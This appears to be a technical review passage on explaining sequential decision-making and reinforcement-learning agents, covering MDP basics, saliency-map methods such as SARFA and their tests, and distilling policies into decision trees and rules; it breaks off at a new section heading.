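# Explaining Sequential Decision-Making Systems: Complex Environments, Different Audiences and the Standards for a Good Explanation

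## Policies, environments and what there is to explain

*Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report by Baier, Keane and colleagues of a research seminar held in September 2024, defines sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time that serves a goal, an objective or a reward. Under this definition, earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states can all influence each decision. The machines and programs that make decisions this way include chess engines, driving policies, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out office tasks. Research on explaining these systems tries to give people a usable account of their behaviour, such as why a car braked, what a robot will do next or when a program is likely to fail.

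The work is part of explainable AI (XAI), the wider effort to make the output of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. Much of XAI developed around classifiers, which take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. A system that acts over time is harder to explain, because a choice that looks odd now may prove useful fifty steps later, and the reasons for it may lie in events that the person asking never saw.

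### Agents, environments and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns how to behave by trial and error from numerical feedback. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook. The *agent* learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's condition, the *state*, and selects an *action*. One step later, it receives a number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. The record of states, actions and rewards from one run is a *trajectory*. The *task* is what the agent should achieve, and in RL the reward expresses it. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a robot learning to escape a maze often gets −1 for every step it spends there.

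Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors are outside the agent even though they are inside the robot. This distinction matters when explaining why a robot stopped halfway down a corridor, because a decision to stop is a fact about the agent but a jammed wheel is not.

Researchers usually write the whole problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give it as a tuple of five parts:

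M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

In a Markov decision process, S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R gives the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much a future reward counts relative to an immediate one. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Real agents often observe less than the full state, and then have to work from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states they might be in.

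The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. It may fix one action for each state or assign probabilities to several. The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows its policy afterwards. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual formula:

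Q^π(s, a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

E stands for the expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest attainable Q-value.

In a small problem, a table can hold the Q-value of every action in every state, and anyone can look up these values, although they still leave much unexplained. Large or continuous state spaces rule out such a table, as Milani and colleagues note, so most methods store the policy or its values in a neural network, whose numerical weights a reader cannot interpret.

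### A delivery robot with two corridors

Take a robot that carries parcels from a loading bay to an office. It earns +10 on arrival and pays 1 for every step. At a junction it can turn into a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor takes 4 steps when it is clear, and 12 when something blocks it and the robot has to work its way round. Blockages occur on 20% of runs. The long corridor always takes 6 steps. From the junction the robot cannot see whether the short corridor is clear, so the blockage enters the MDP as chance: the action "short" leads into a clear corridor with probability 0.8 and into a blocked one with probability 0.2. Without discounting (γ = 1), the two action values are:

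Q(junction, short) = 0.8 × (10 − 4) + 0.2 × (10 − 12) = 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.4

Q(junction, long) = 10 − 6 = 4.0

The best policy takes the short corridor. With γ = 0.9 the values drop to about 2.3 and 1.2, but the choice stays the same. Without discounting, both corridors are worth 4.0 at a blockage rate of 25%, and above that rate the long one is better.

These figures may be enough of an explanation for an engineer. They are less helpful to an office worker who finds the robot stuck behind a stack of chairs, heading for a return of −2 when the other corridor would have yielded 4. To understand why the choice was right despite the bad result, the worker has to consider the four runs in five that go well, which nobody in the corridor that morning saw.

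### What may need explaining

People who ask for an explanation of the robot may be asking about quite different things.

| Object of explanation | A question about the robot | What the answer draws on |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | Why did it turn into the short corridor? | The state at the junction and the values of the two actions |
| A trajectory | Why did this delivery take 12 steps? | The order of events, including the blockage |
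| The whole policy | When does it ever take the long corridor? | Its choices across all states |
| The learning algorithm | How did it come to prefer the short corridor? | Training runs, exploration, the rule for updating values |
| The environment and the goal | How often do blockages occur, and why does a step cost 1? | Transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor |

The table combines two schemes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues), an overview for the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI, groups decisions of any length as one thing to explain and adds two others, the algorithm and the environment. The environment category includes any mismatch between the agent's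 model of the world and the world itself. Milani and colleagues classify methods differently, with a category for the training experiences and the parts of the MDP that led to the agent's behaviour. Saulières acknowledges that the field has no consensus on how to classify its methods.

Some of this disagreement has consequences. Milani and colleagues left out papers that explain only the environment, because they were interested in the agent's learning and behaviour. For the delivery robot, this would leave out something important, because its choice of corridor depends on the 20% chance that chairs block the short one. Someone who believes the chance is 50% will think the robot foolish however well an engineer explains the policy. The choice can depend just as much on the goal. If the designer had added a penalty of 3 for any delivery that takes more than eight steps, the short corridor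 would be worth 3.8 and the robot would take the long one. Someone puzzled about why the robot risks late deliveries needs an explanation of the reward, which a person chose, before an explanation of the network.

### Local and global, in two directions

XAI researchers usually divide explanations by scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, and a *global* explanation accounts for the whole policy. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives at once, still draws the distinction this way. Explanations of a classifier need only one scale, from a single input to all inputs. The reinforcement-learning group at the 2024 seminar pointed out that explanations of sequential decisions need two scales, one for how many states an explanation covers and one for how long a period it covers.

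The explanation "It turned here because the short corridor is worth 4.4 and the long one 4.0" is local on both axes, since it covers one state and one step. "From this junction it will drive for 4 steps, or for 12 if it meets an obstacle" starts from a single state but extends over time. "At any junction, with the battery below a fifth, it turns towards the charger" covers many states but only one step in each. An account of how the robot spends a full working day is global on both axes.

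In their summary of the seminar, Baier and colleagues complain that many existing approaches either explain isolated actions or summarise entire policies at too high a level to help. These are opposite corners on the two axes, and many questions people ask about a robot lie somewhere between them.

### What a one-shot classifier lacks

A classifier fits the definition of a sequential decision-maker only trivially, because it stops after one step. The AAAI overview acknowledges this but argues that the trivial case is less interesting to explain.

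One difficulty is that an action's consequences arrive late. The value of the turn at the junction depends on what happens over the next 4 to 12 steps. Baier and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers who apply these methods to a policy network may well learn which features drove the choice of an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows.

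Goals extend over time too. An agent may have to reach a particular state, maximise a sum of rewards, or produce a trajectory of a certain kind, such as visiting every office before noon without entering the laboratory. A single action is therefore hard to judge on its own, since driving past an office may be fine at nine o'clock but a mistake at five to twelve.

There is also a gap between deciding and executing. The robot chooses a route at the junction and then encounters the chairs. People may ask why something happened that the agent's model did not include, or why the agent dropped its plan halfway. These questions do not arise for a classifier. Somebody must also decide when to explain. An agent can treat explaining as one more action, which takes up the listener's attention and works better at some moments than at others.

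Agents are also harder to probe than classifiers. Researchers can feed a classifier any picture and watch the label change, but the seminar participants noted that researchers cannot so easily sample anywhere in an agent's state space. An invented observation may describe a situation that never arises, so the policy's response to it may be poor evidence of how the agent behaves. There is also more to describe in an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) traces the extra complexity of RL over classifier training to the generality of the framework, which leaves open what the agent's internal state contains, what form the policy takes and how to update both.

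### Slot machines as a test case

The boundary of sequential decision-making is less obvious than the robot example suggests. The seminar's reinforcement-learning group required an environment with a non-trivial state, meaning that the environment can be in more than one condition. The group tested this definition on the *k-armed bandit*, a textbook problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces k machines, each with a fixed payout rate, and pulls one lever at a time. The plain bandit does not meet the definition, because the machines and their rates stay the same after any number of pulls. If the rates drift over time, the problem qualifies, since the gambler now has to keep track of the change.

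This is a sensible place to draw the line for explanation. If the payout rates are fixed, "machine 3 has the best record" is a complete reason for choosing it, whatever the order of the pulls. If the rates drift, machine 3 may have the best lifetime record and still be the wrong choice because it has paid nothing in the last fifty pulls, so the explanation must take order into account.

Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. The seminar's summary definition requires only related decisions that earlier ones can influence. A gambler who is still learning a slot machine's fixed rates meets that condition, because every pull informs the next. Sutton and Barto describe MDPs as problems in which actions influence later situations, whereas a slot machine may drift regardless of what the gambler does. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats the bandit as a single-step MDP. The seminar group did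 not think its own distinctions were perfect. The organisers mention a medical practitioner who works through automated diagnoses of successive parts of an MRI scan, and who may want an explanation of the whole series that never refers to a policy or a reward. The boundary seems to be a matter of degree. A one-shot explanation will cover less when past choices and changing conditions have more influence on the present decision.

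### Terms for judging an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the system arrived at its output. Suppose the delivery robot turns into the short corridor because its network responds to a bright window at the far end, which marked the right way during training. "It is the quicker route on average" would then be plausible, and even true of the corridor, but unfaithful. If someone drew the blinds, the robot might miss the turn. Since nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that different proxies rest on different assumptions and that their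 results can vary across tasks and models.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model *simulatable* when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In their forward simulation test, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, then predicts what the model would do with an altered input. Participants first make predictions without explanations to provide a baseline. If the delivery robot plans its route from a map, a counterfactual question might be which way it would turn if the long corridor took only 5 steps. It would go the long way, at 5.0 against 4.4 for the other route. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) says that this measure shifts attention from internal faithfulness to downstream usefulness.

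A *mental model* is a person's picture of how the agent works and what it will do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman et al., 2018) equates it with the user's understanding of the system. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps the user interpret, predict and mentally simulate the system, and know its limits. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) includes the person's beliefs about the agent's goals and capabilities in the mental model, and argues that an agent must plan with an estimate of those beliefs for people to find its behaviour explainable.

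One of these properties can be present without the others. An office worker who thinks that the robot always takes the shortest corridor will predict this junction correctly from a wrong mental model, but the same belief will give a wrong prediction for a robot whose policy accounts for a blockage rate above 25%. A printout of every weight in the robot's network would be perfectly faithful but would help almost nobody predict anything. Definitions of explanation differ over which of these properties matters most.

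### History

Programs that explain their decisions are older than the present field. Developers of medical expert systems such as MYCIN, a rule-based diagnosis program of the 1970s, found that doctors would not accept an unexplained diagnosis, so they made the programs explain how they had reached it. Debrief, from 1994, let agents in simulated air combat justify their actions after a mission. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a system influenced by both. The system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player commands about 120 soldiers. After a battle, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing. The developers called this feature, which explained sequential behaviour, "Explainable AI (XAI)".

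The term became the name of a field through DARPA, the US military's research agency, which formulated an XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's toolkit site. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe its purpose as creating systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. The AAAI overview says that many early advances in the field centred on one-shot classifiers, and Milani and colleagues describe the programme as widening from supervised learning to RL. Yet Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already offered prospective bidders two challenge areas: classifying multimedia data, and reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles such as drones. The focus on classifiers therefore seems to come more from the research that followed than from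 the original brief. Work on RL agents did increase. Milani and colleagues chose 49 representative papers in 2022, and Saulières, with broader criteria, reviewed more than 250 in 2026. In September 2024, researchers from planning, reinforcement learning, robotics, game AI and cognitive science met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to build a shared taxonomy. The AAAI overview of 2026 grew out of that meeting and still lists a unified taxonomy among the critical next steps.

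## High-dimensional observations: saliency maps and simplified copies of a policy

Two action values were enough to explain the delivery robot's choice of corridor because its state had a simple name, "at the junction". A robot that steers by camera instead receives a grid of brightness values, which has no such name, and its policy is a function of all the values together.

Much of the research on such policies uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) shrank each frame to a grey square of 80 × 80 pixels, so their networks received 6,400 numbers at every time step. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^6400 possible frames, a number with more than 1,900 digits and far too many for a table of states and actions. A single pixel also means nothing to a person. The ball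 in Pong lights up different pixels as it moves, so a large weight on one pixel reveals little about why the paddle moved.

Sensor readings at least have names, but there can be many of them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated road junction where the car observes six numbers for each of up to 15 vehicles, 90 in all. The right response to one vehicle's speed depends on where the others are.

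Researchers deal with this in two main ways. They can mark the parts of the observation that the network's choice depends on, which gives a *saliency map*. Or they can train a simpler model to imitate the network and examine that model instead, which is called *distillation*.

### Blurring one patch at a time

The simplest saliency maps use gradients: for each pixel, they record how fast the network's output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to interpret, because the change that moves the output most may turn the frame into something the game could never show. They chose to remove information instead, by blurring a small region and measuring the effect. The blurred frame is:

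Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

Here Iₜ is the frame at time t and A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of the whole frame. M(i, j) is a mask whose values are highest at position (i, j) and fade towards 0 within a few pixels, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge. If the smudge covers the ball, the network still receives evidence of a ball but less evidence of where it is. The saliency of the position is then:

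S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

πᵤ stands for the scores that the network gives the actions before it converts them into probabilities. I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the smudge in the last frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs per frame instead of 6,400, and laid the scores over the picture as a colour. They made another map in the same way from the network's estimate of its future reward.

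Saliency maps changed the researchers' explanation of a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But before the shot, the maps highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by carrying out a fixed series of moves.

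Low saliency on the ball may instead mean only that the latest frame added little information about it. The method blurs only that frame, and the network also has a memory that may already hold the ball's path. Blurring also leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged, so a saliency map may fail to mark an empty stretch of floor even when the policy depends on its being empty.

The best support for the method comes from a test in which Greydanus and colleagues knew what the maps should highlight. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded an expert program's move for some agents and were random for the control agents. All the agents reached at least human baselines, and nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games tested, with the hint pixels salient for the agents that had learned to follow them. When 31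 students compared two Breakout agents, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified the saliency only in this test, using a feature they had added themselves.

### SARFA: saliency for one particular action

A blur can change the network's scores for any action, and the formula above adds up all the changes, so the result can mislead when someone asks about one move. If someone asks why a chess program moved its bishop, for example, the queen will look important even if it had nothing to do with that choice, because removing the queen changes the value of nearly every move.

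Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this. In their main example, the chess engine Stockfish makes a bishop move that traps a black rook and queen. Older formulas also highlight the white queen, which has no part in the trap, and a black pawn whose removal only improves a different move.

SARFA removes a feature f, such as the piece on one square, which turns state s into s′. It then compares the action values before and after, using only actions that are legal in both states. Call the action to be explained â. Its relative value is:

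P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

The drop Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) measures *specificity*. If the removal lowers the value of every action equally, Δp is zero. To measure *relevance*, SARFA leaves â out and calculates the same kind of shares among the remaining actions, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, gives the size of the shift. SARFA turns D into a similarity score and combines the two quantities by their harmonic mean:

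K = 1 / (1 + D)

S[f] = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the program can choose between three moves worth 2, 1 and 0, and plays the one worth 2. Three pieces would then score as follows.

| Effect of removing the piece | New values | Drop in Q(s, â) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
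| Only the weakest move gains 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The plain drop in Q, the score Iyer and colleagues used in 2018, marks the piece that every move depends on, while SARFA correctly does not. SARFA is less successful with the piece whose removal only improves a rival move. Its score for that piece falls to 0.48 but stays well above zero, because the chosen move's share still shrinks and K offsets only part of that.

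Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their marks better than the older methods' maps. Forty weaker players also solved more puzzles when shown SARFA's maps. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with experts is evidence that a map is plausible, but weaker evidence that it is faithful, because an engine's choice of move may depend on factors that no expert considered.

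### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side so the ball can bounce around behind the wall. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested such inferences in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

Atrey and colleagues first searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated a salient region as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the 46 were accompanied by any further experiment. Some would be hard to test. One claim was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is difficult to imagine a result that would prove this wrong. They recommended a stricter form of claim, which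 states that a concept is salient, that the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and that this representation produces a certain behaviour. Each part then implies a prediction about what will happen when the scene changes.

To change the scene, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. The experimenter alters the game itself and the game then renders the frame, so the network receives an image without the artificial smudges that blurring adds. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient maps, blur maps and maps that mask whole objects.

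In Breakout, they shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the tunnel wherever it is, but the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the wall, whether or not they reflected the ball and paddle with it.

Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every path while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward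 and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 and was statistically significant for only one of the four changes.

They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames, distance and saliency had almost no consistent relation for the five enemies. Moving the enemies nearer or farther had no significant effect on the saliency of any of them.

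In Breakout, the saliency map may have been accurate and only the human interpretation of it wrong. An agent that had mostly dug tunnels in one place may have learned that place rather than the general idea of a tunnel. The test assumes that a policy should treat a shifted wall like the original, but training does not guarantee this. The Amidar result is harder to reconcile with accurate maps, because manipulating the score changed the agent's behaviour but not the maps. Still, the evidence comes from two games and one training method.

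Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring an agent and forming hypotheses, but not for explaining it without further tests. Greydanus and colleagues had already given a good example of such exploration. According to the maps, their weak Ms Pac-Man agents did not track the ghosts, so the researchers examined the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which anyone can check without the maps.

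### Newer tests of attribution

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier use of saliency on agents as mainly exploratory, and proposes measuring *attention trajectories*, or how attention patterns shift during training. Other researchers have developed tests for the maps themselves. Saulières describes a 2022 comparison of five perturbation methods that used two such tests. In a *sanity check*, researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The map should change a great deal, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. In an *insertion* test, they start from a corrupted picture and restore the most salient pixels first.

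*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies similar tests to networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. Altering only the stop with the highest attribution score changed the network's next decision in about 47–52% of steps, so the scores did identify inputs that mattered. The decision changed less often when the network had random weights, but the gap varied by design. For one design, the trained network's decisions changed only about 1.7 times as often as the random network's, compared with 3.5 times or more for others. Part of what that design's attribution scores picked up therefore came from the architecture rather than learning.

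The same experiments compared three gradient-based attribution methods. On average, their rates of changed decisions were within 0.02 of each other, yet they highlighted different kinds of input. Two methods can therefore pass a deletion test equally well while explaining the same decisions differently.

*Shapley values*, from the theory of cooperative games, offer a more principled way to share out credit. The credit for feature i is its average contribution over all the combinations of other features it could join:

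φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum is over every set C of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the features in C are known. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between a feature's influence on the agent's behaviour, on the outcomes it obtains and on its predictions. A feature can influence one of these and not another. For instance, seeing a clock might improve a robot's forecast of a delivery time without affecting its route.

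The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows as 2ⁿ for n features, according to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That means 131,072 combinations for 17 sensor values and 2^6400 for the Atari frame, so large problems need approximations. There is also no obvious way to hide a feature from a trained network. *ReShap* (2026) warns that simple masking may produce states unlike any in training, making the attributions unreliable. Greydanus and colleagues used a gentle blur because of the same problem.

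Maier and colleagues trace all these difficulties to a lack of ground truth, since nobody knows the real reason behind a deep network's choice. They have rebuilt the Atari console as differentiable software that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on all 64 supported games. Researchers can now compare an attribution with the known chain of causes from joystick to pixel. This will test attribution methods on a complex machine, but it will not explain the network that plays the game. The experiments so far cover the console but not trained agents.

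### Copying a policy into a tree

Distillation replaces the network with something a person can read, usually a *decision tree*. Each branching point of the tree asks a question, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each leaf names an action. The usual measure of a copy's quality is its *fidelity*, the share of states in which the copy π̂ picks the same action as the original π:

F(π̂, π) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

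The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of test states. A copy of the delivery robot's policy that agrees with it in 940 of 1,000 recorded states has a fidelity of 0.94. Fidelity depends on where the test states come from, and will usually be lower if they include situations that were rare in the copy's training.

Each additional level of a tree can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth 3 has up to 8 leaves and one of depth 10 has up to 1,024. A single decision in the deeper tree still takes at most ten questions, so the tree can give a short local explanation, but as a global explanation it is a list of up to 1,024 cases. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes deep trees because people can always look up the rules behind an action but cannot work through the tree themselves.

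The standard method for building such trees is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make policies easier to verify. It adapts an earlier imitation method called DAGGER. A tree that learns only from the network's own games will make small mistakes, drift into situations the network never entered and have no idea what to do there. DAGGER lets the student play and has the teacher correct it. VIPER works like this:

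1. Let the current tree play several games and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the network plays.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add the pairs to a growing data set.
3. Draw a training set from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight, w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
4. Train a new tree on this set and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that does best in tests.

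V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, so the weight measures how much return the worst possible action would lose. At the delivery robot's junction, where the two corridors have expected returns of 4.4 and 4.0, the weight is only 0.4. At the top of a staircase, where the right action has an expected return of 5 and the wrong one −20, the weight is 25. The staircase state is about 60 times as likely to enter the training set, which focuses the tree's limited number of questions on decisions where a mistake would lose a lot of return.

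Bastani and colleagues show why weights are needed with an example in which agreement alone ranks two policies in the wrong order. An agent in a row of states should walk left and turn down just before the end, within a time limit of 300 steps. A policy that always goes left makes only one error, at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy in 299 steps but reaches a reward nearly as large. Fidelity alone can therefore be a poor guide to how well a copy performs.

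On Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) with a perfect average score of 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. The smaller tree was also easy to check, since calculating how far the input could change before the action changed took under three seconds per state. A verification tool for neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

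Later evaluations of the weights are less favorable. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) finds that they offer little benefit over DAGGER for trees small enough to interpret. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's but shows that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

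The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, which Bastani and colleagues had extracted from the images beforehand. Other systems use a separate neural network to find the objects, and *ReShap* trains its copy on a compact list of features from an image-processing network. These features make a small tree possible, but a question in the tree about a feature explains nothing if nobody knows what the feature stands for. The hard part of a high-dimensional observation, turning pixels into things people can name, happens before the tree receives its input.

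### Rules for continuous actions and for warehouse robots

An agent that controls a motor chooses a force from a continuous range, so a decision tree whose leaves each contain one fixed force needs a great many leaves to imitate it. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to imitate a network on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves scored close to the policies they imitated on most tasks, but much lower on half-cheetah and a walking robot.

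*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two changes to the tree. Each split can test a combination of several features, in the form w · x ≤ b, so the boundaries between regions can be slanted. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action instead of a constant. ORCAID records the network's play, groups similar states so that common situations do not dominate, and adds noise to cover nearby states. It then searches for the splits that leave the smallest error, merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula, and writes the result as rules. Like VIPER, it lets the copy play and retrains it on the network's corrections.

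For Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, two rules performed as well as the original network. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4, where x is the car's position, and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where v is its speed. The conditions for choosing between them also use weighted sums. ORCAID's models are short partly because each condition can combine several variables, but a condition on a weighted sum of five joint angles is harder to understand than a condition on one angle.

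Because continuous actions almost never match exactly, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured fidelity as the mean squared difference between the two policies' actions. They tested nine control tasks, averaging nine runs for each and playing 1,000 episodes per model. ORCAID was generally closest to the network, followed by Cubist, an older rule-learning method that needed larger models. Cubist earned slightly more reward on half-cheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error. Ordinary trees and another rule method, RuleFit, sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's reward. A smaller error did not always mean a higher reward, because tiny differences in actions can build up over an episode.

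The rules also helped find faults in the original policy. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored a rule, for example from leaning left to leaning right, and made the network follow the mirrored version. On a double pendulum, 38% of these trials improved the reward, by up to 5.0%. On half-cheetah, 14% did, compared with 19% for ordinary trees. Language models rather than people graded how understandable the rules were. The largest task had 17 state values, far fewer than 6,400 pixels.

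Veronese and colleagues extract logical rules instead of formulas. They use *inductive logic programming*, which starts with a human-written vocabulary, such as "a requested shelf lies to the north at distance D". Each recorded step becomes an example of a situation in which the agent took one action and none of the others. A solver then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

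They tried it on two simulated warehouse robots that fetch shelves on an 11 × 10 grid and see only the cells around them. Under one rule, a robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north, which makes sense immediately. Under another, it goes forward whenever it is carrying a requested shelf and another robot is to the east, at any visible distance. This second rule is just as easy to read, but nothing in it indicates why the robot should go forward.

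To measure how well the rules cover the robots' behaviour, Veronese and colleagues use an *activation rate*:

α(a) = (steps where the agent took a and the rules allow a) / (steps where the agent took a)

The overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules failed to account for most of what the robots did. The rules captured picking up a shelf much more easily than moving, perhaps because a robot can reach the same place by many routes. The pickup rules also worked well in larger warehouses. The measure is more lenient than fidelity because it does not penalise a rule for allowing actions that the agent did not take, so a rule that always allowed every action would score 100%.

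### Agreement for different reasons

A copy may make the same choices as the network for different reasons. The network of the delivery robot described earlier responds to a bright window at the end of the short corridor. A tree trained on a month of sunny mornings might learn the rule "at the junction, turn into the short corridor" and reach a fidelity of 1. When someone closes the blinds, the network may miss the turn, but the tree will still predict it.

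*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) relates this to Cynthia Rudin's well-known 2019 argument that an approximate copy adds another layer of opacity and another source of error, because people must trust the copy as well as the original. Maier and colleagues make a similar point about XDQN, which trains a transparent model to mimic a Q-learning network. They argue that the strongest evidence of XDQN's correctness is its agreement with another black box.

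A copy can also have a fault that the network does not. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They then used a verification program and found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, although nobody could rule out others. Someone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly reported this weakness in the network.

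Outside reinforcement learning, Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that simple linear copies of a network that predicts numbers could match its outputs closely but miss whatever made it more accurate than a simple model. Some copies did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. If the same holds for policies, a copy may reproduce the routine decisions but miss the ones that made the network worth using.

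One remedy is to require the copy to match the policy exactly, π̂(s) = π(s), in every state in the domain rather than only in a sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that enforce this for predictive models, along with guarantees that fall between sampled and exact agreement. An exact copy would show what the policy does in every state, which is enough for many safety questions, but it would not show how the network arrives at its choices.

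### Policies that are trees from the start

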